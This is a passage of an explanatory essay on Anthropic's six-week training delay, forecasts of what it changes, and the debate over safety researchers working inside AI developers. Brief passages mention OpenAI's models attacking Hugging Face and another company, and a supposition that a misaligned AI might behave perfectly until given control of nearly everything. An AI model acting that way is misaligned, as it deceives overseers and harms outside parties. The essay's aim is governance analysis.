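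The delay also had commercial and political advantages. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. The company had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering less than two weeks earlier, and power in Washington was about to shift towards politicians who wanted stricter rules. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not panic, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay.

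### How six weeks became two or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated a far smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Its median estimate, given in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), was two to three days.

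The main reason is that Anthropic continued its other research. A training run that starts in January can use everything the company's researchers have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than the earlier run would have, and the company recovers much of the lost time. It cannot recover the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks they went without it.

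The forecasters also modelled waiting periods like the ones Amodei described. They estimated how long these would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What the forecasters assumed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | The wait applies throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, and 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
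| 60- to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |

A short wait can do more than one long delay because it is repeated with every new model. In these estimates, it postpones automated AI research by roughly one waiting period and automated white-collar work by roughly two. But the 14-day figure assumes that the practice continues throughout the takeoff, and Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. If the company dropped it after one or two models, most of the benefit would disappear.

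The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. His group favours the much stronger step of pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Its members therefore have reason to see six weeks as too little, though they welcomed the 14-day wait and published an estimate of its benefits.

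Amodei's expectation that research would make up "far from all" of the delay does not necessarily contradict the forecast, because he and the forecasters were estimating different delays. Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late even if the most dangerous systems, which might be several models away, arrive almost on time.

A forecast of days lost also leaves out how Anthropic uses them. If its staff fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal the new model, the delay could prevent a disaster without postponing any capability. For the same reason, moving more than 100 people to safety work may matter more than the number of days lost. Anthropic could have moved them without delaying the training run, but the delay gives them time to finish some of the work before it starts.

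### Whether restraint spreads to rivals

Amodei's larger argument for such measures is what he calls the "Race to the Top": Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and shows that a company can do so and still succeed, and competitors then copy it to attract staff and customers. In his second essay, he says that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

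This is a version of the bargaining power that Belfield found among AI workers in 2020. An engineer who chooses one employer over another puts pressure on the company they turn down, without signing a petition or resigning. It also means that a company's restraint could have a benefit beyond its own models, which matters if a six-week delay at one developer achieves almost nothing by itself.

Amodei admits that the strategy of staying in the lead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this tension undermines the argument, because Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and is encouraging competitors to do both. He considers the safety standards at the "top" of that race still "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the tradeoff is worthwhile. Amodei also concedes that a company can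 lead by example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but has a smaller doubt about it. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, because they need to fit its culture. If they then give other companies the same explanation, those companies may overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the results are usually good.

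The embedded evaluators are the best recent evidence for Amodei's view. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI named its own two months later. But the White House had encouraged the same step, and OpenAI had to restore trust after its models attacked another company. Either reason might have led OpenAI to name evaluators without Anthropic's example.

The training delay is too recent to have visibly affected competitors by early December. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training in the summer, so Anthropic was not the first to do so. Both companies' leaders also keep asking for rules that would bind everyone, which suggests they don't expect setting an example to be enough. If competitors train their next models on schedule, Anthropic will have to decide in January whether it can extend the delay.

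## The dispute over relying on insiders

Amodei's "Race to the Top" works only if people who care about safety want jobs at AI developers. Many do, and some plans for a fast takeoff count on them to be there when a company builds something dangerous. The case for placing them there has four premises:

1. Developers will make the decisive choices about dangerous AI.
2. In a fast takeoff, outsiders will learn of those choices too late to affect them.
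3. Insiders can change some of those choices.
4. The good that insiders do outweighs the help they give the company.

Someone can accept the first three points and still reject relying on insiders, because a company may gain more from an employee's work than the world gains from that employee's influence. Several of the strategy's best-known defenders work at developers themselves, so they are well informed but have a stake in the answer.

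### Who will make the decisive choices

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that only a competitive frontier company can reduce AI risk in certain ways. For example, it can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, or study how the most powerful models behave in use and publish the results. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety work at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that December that company safety teams probably have more influence than anyone else on the technical work of making AI safe.

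Critics reply that the most important choice is whether to build such systems at all, and that companies racing each other are badly placed to make it. They think worried people should work on laws and treaties. Karnofsky partly agrees, since he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. But he thinks companies are easier to influence than governments, where many parties fight over every line of a law. He cites the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which animal welfare advocates made fast progress once they began asking food companies for pledges, because the change was cheap. He estimates that companies have kept about half of the pledges, perhaps more.

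The egg campaign is a good argument for putting pressure on companies, but the campaigners did not work for those companies. Outsiders have also influenced AI developers' technical work. Shah said the most useful outside research for his team had been Redwood Research's work on AI control, the study of ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, gives the critics a better reply in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but argues that most proposals for a slowdown are meant to buy time for safety research, so somebody has to do that research. He adds that companies can make restraint more likely by sharing credible evidence of danger.

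### How much sooner insiders know

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research reached his estimate that insiders are 2.5 months ahead by comparing two imaginary offers. One was a crystal ball that would show him everything he would otherwise know n months later. The other was a job at a frontier developer, with the private information that came with it. He asked how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well, and considered three kinds of information:

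- **Safety practice** matters most. Employees know much more about how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong and how colleagues react to evidence of misalignment.
- **Capabilities** come next. OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, but companies now release most models soon after testing them.
- **Algorithms** matter least. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones, so he doubts that companies have many secrets important to safety.

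The result is an informed guess, because Shlegeris got similar answers from developers' staff but has not done a proper survey. He also talks to those staff constantly, so a legislator or journalist probably knows much less than he does. Employees learn little about competitors, and their company may keep some projects from them. Even so, he thinks a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from his own to the chief executive's.

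In a fast takeoff, the same 2.5-month gap could represent more progress. If research ran ten times as fast as it does now, the gap would equal 25 months of progress at today's pace. The gap could also grow in calendar time if the leading company stopped releasing its best models or sold only finished applications that reveal little about the underlying models.

Shah doubts events will move so quickly. He expects the first AI systems that can do a researcher's job to be expensive and inefficient, so that years pass between their arrival and a full intelligence explosion. This would give outsiders more time to respond. He still expects governance to fall behind, because an AI that is good at technical research may not help with policy, and people who work on governance may not want to use it.

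Outsiders could also get information without relying on an employee's conscience. California's SB 53 already requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally, and METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic. Neither fully solves the problem, because three months is a long time in a fast takeoff and the evaluators are there at Anthropic's invitation. An employee might learn of a danger early, but that knowledge is useful only if the employee can act on it or safely tell someone who can.

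### Small changes and large ones

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once doubted that a safety team could achieve much. He assumed that someone was already working on any change that would make money, and that nobody would allow any other. In September 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he now considers this badly wrong. He argued that everyone at a developer is busy and nobody has the job of searching the whole company for missed improvements, so many safety measures that nobody opposes will not happen for a long time unless a safety team does the work.

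Besides how much a measure reduces a danger, Nanda considers its side effects for ordinary users, its running costs and how many other teams it affects. Suppose researchers found the part of a model that represents "be ethical" and wanted to turn it up whenever the model answered. This would take almost no extra computing power, but engineers would have to change complicated code that many teams share, and some of those teams would worry about the change breaking their own work. A separate program that reads the model's finished answers is much easier to add.

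Shah describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model such as Gemini must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly harm something else. Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises outsiders to think of developers as "apathetic" instead of hostile, and to show exactly what a company should do and why the change won't interfere with anything else.

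Strategic decisions, such as whether to release a model or sign a contract, are harder to change because somebody usually wants the release or contract to go ahead. Wiblin told Nanda that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was pessimistic about technical staff who joined companies hoping to influence such decisions. Persuading managers takes particular skills and a lot of time, and researchers spend most of their time on research. Nanda saw some truth in this, but he thinks a researcher can become an adviser managers trust, and he credits Shah with making DeepMind safer this way.

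Past cases roughly fit this distinction. Anthropic's safety staff got about a week to run more tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power it expected, and Alex Turner failed to stop Google's Pentagon deal.

The main objection is that small technical changes may not matter much if the real danger is a decision to build or use a model at all. Karnofsky answers that the aim is to improve the situation, even if it remains bad, and that some easy measures could reduce the risk a great deal. Nanda adds that a measure introduced for today's problems makes it easier to add a version aimed at more serious ones. Developers already monitor for misuse, for example, and can extend that monitoring to misaligned models. But when a monitor finds something alarming, someone still has to make the strategic decision whether to stop using the model.

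### Bargaining before joining

Applicants may have leverage that new employees lack. A company that has made someone an offer already wants them, and its recruiters may have to explain a refusal to their managers. The applicant can ask for a larger alignment team, better security or stronger protection for whistleblowers, and say that this would make the offer easier to accept. An applicant who declines can tell the recruiter which missing practice was the reason. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this pressure.

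Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated terms that require the company's approval only for public writing about his own work there. He can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. This concession covered only his own job, and the evidence that applicants have changed a company's wider policies is mostly anecdotal.

Most applicants are also easier to replace than Carlsmith. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher about to join a developer's safety team, notes that many more people want such jobs than the teams can hire. The company must also believe that the applicant might refuse, and an applicant who thinks the job is the best way to prevent a catastrophe will find that hard to convey. Even a successful applicant may get only a promise. OpenAI's pledge of computing power attracted researchers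 in 2023, but they did not get what they expected, so it is safer to ask the company to make the change before the job starts.

### What insiders give the company

Carlsmith makes one of the fullest cases that joining does more good than harm. He puts the chance that the technology Anthropic is building destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he expects the useful things Anthropic does to outweigh its contribution to the AI race. He also thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm overall. An AI industry without Anthropic seems worse to him, though he acknowledges that the comparison should include what its staff would be doing instead.

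Karnofsky argues that if everyone who shared his worries left the field, AI would slow down only slightly, because other people would take over the investment and much of the work. He would welcome slower progress but thinks the loss of safety work would outweigh the benefit. As he told Wiblin, he has a large personal interest in the question because he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a big financial stake in the company.

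Remmelt Ellen, by contrast, argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies build and sell more capable ones. He adds that managers can move safety researchers to commercial work, and that those who refuse may lose their jobs. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that even jobs outside safety could be the best step for some people.

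Much of this dispute depends on how easily the company could replace the person. Supporters sometimes say that someone else would do the work anyway, so joining cannot speed up AI much. But if a safety team has many good applicants, someone else would do much of the safety work too. The argument for joining is strongest for people who would be easy to replace in capabilities work but hard to replace in reducing risk. A rare specialist in detecting sabotage by AI might qualify, but an ordinary engineer who is worried about risk probably doesn't, unless they eventually change a decision because of that worry.

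Insiders also lend their employer legitimacy. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Carlsmith tries to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic, so that nobody takes his working there as an endorsement. But employing a candid critic can also make a company look trustworthy.

The US government used doubters in a similar way during the Vietnam War. Thomson (1968), who had spent five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* that officials with private doubts about the war often got the job of calming its critics because they seemed best able to do it. One such colleague spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war.

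Working at a developer can also change what a person believes. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that people's views tend to move towards those of the people around them, perhaps too slowly for them to notice. The new views may be more accurate, since colleagues know things that outsiders do not. Carlsmith published his main views before joining Anthropic and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions. This is reasonable, but if his views do change, he and everyone else will have to work out whether he was persuaded or just conformed. They can at least compare his new views with his earlier writing and ask what evidence caused the change.

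Equity gives employees a more direct reason to play down risks. This is most dangerous when they decide on releases, because they can put the value of their own shares ahead of safety. Carlsmith intends to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose value. Daniel Kokotajlo went much further, giving up most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. His choice shows that employees with equity can still speak out, but a strategy that needs many people to make such a sacrifice is unlikely to work.

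### Saving influence for the decision that matters most

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed quiet about one decision so they would have more influence over later ones, and then had the same reason to stay quiet again. Speaking up did not necessarily help. George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the administration's in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues periodically invited him to make his case, felt they had given it a fair hearing, and kept escalating the war. Thomson acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had said nothing.

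The same worry came up in the comments on Ellen's post. One reader argued that no insider had yet blown the whistle because existing models did not threaten humanity, and expected employees to risk their careers once a model did. Ellen thought this left almost no margin for error. He feared that by the time AI could do much of a company's work, the company would be too powerful to restrain.

Insiders sometimes have good reasons to hold back. Colleagues will soon stop listening to someone who calls every new model dangerous. Nanda wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering as well as real problems, because he thinks this is the only way to be listened to when something serious happens. Carlsmith similarly thinks Anthropic should use its "crying danger" points wisely. An employee who resigns over a minor dispute will also no longer be at the company when a major one arises.

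From the outside, saving influence looks the same as never using it, and the person doing it may not know the difference either. Some kinds of evidence could help:

- **Conditions set in advance.** An employee could write down what would make them object publicly or resign, such as a release after a failed safety test, and leave a dated copy with a friend outside the company. If the event happened and the employee did nothing, the friend could ask why. Carlsmith has publicly named one condition: he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted. He also thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, but he has not set out equally clear conditions for that.
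- **Smaller tests.** Someone with real influence should occasionally win an argument that costs the company something. An employee who has never tried has little reason to believe that a larger attempt would succeed.
- **What happens after they speak.** Ball got a regular hearing without stopping the escalation. An adviser whose objections never change a decision may have no influence left to save.
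- **Preparation.** Savings, legal advice and colleagues who have agreed to act together all make a later stand more credible.

Most of this evidence would be private, so it is more useful to insiders and their friends than to the public. It would also help test an assumption behind the whole defence, that insiders lose influence by using it. Using influence may sometimes increase it, since managers who see one warning proved right have more reason to listen to the next.

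### Why a fast takeoff might be different

Insiders may have less influence in a fast takeoff than past cases suggest. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven had more than three months between learning of the contract and winning the promise not to renew it. Several generations of AI might appear in that time if AI systems were doing the research. Secrecy would probably increase as well. As decisions about Vietnam became more urgent, Thomson saw senior generalists take them over, while specialists lost access to papers that officials considered too sensitive for them. Safety researchers at a developer could likewise lose access when their knowledge is most needed.

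Other differences would help insiders. If AI systems replaced most of a company's researchers, each person still needed to direct them would matter more. If 20 people on a research staff of 1,000 threaten to resign, the company can probably manage without that 2%. If the company has cut the staff to 40 and those 20 are still there, they make up half of it. But they gain leverage only if neither AI nor new recruits can do their jobs, and a company that expected trouble could keep the 40 people least likely to object.

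The danger might also be easier to see. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models attacked Hugging Face, and an employee who can point to an event like that can make a case much more easily than one who has only a theory. But a clear warning is not guaranteed. Karnofsky thinks a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Insiders might then have only ambiguous signs to show their managers. Even an obvious danger could lead executives to hurry if they believed a less careful rival was about to build the same thing.

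If Shah is right that a takeoff would last years, staff would have time to organise, and past cases would be a fairly good guide. In a takeoff lasting weeks or months, insiders would depend much more on the authority and access they already had. A safety researcher who needed the right to block a training run would have to obtain it before the takeoff began, because there might be no time to campaign for it later.
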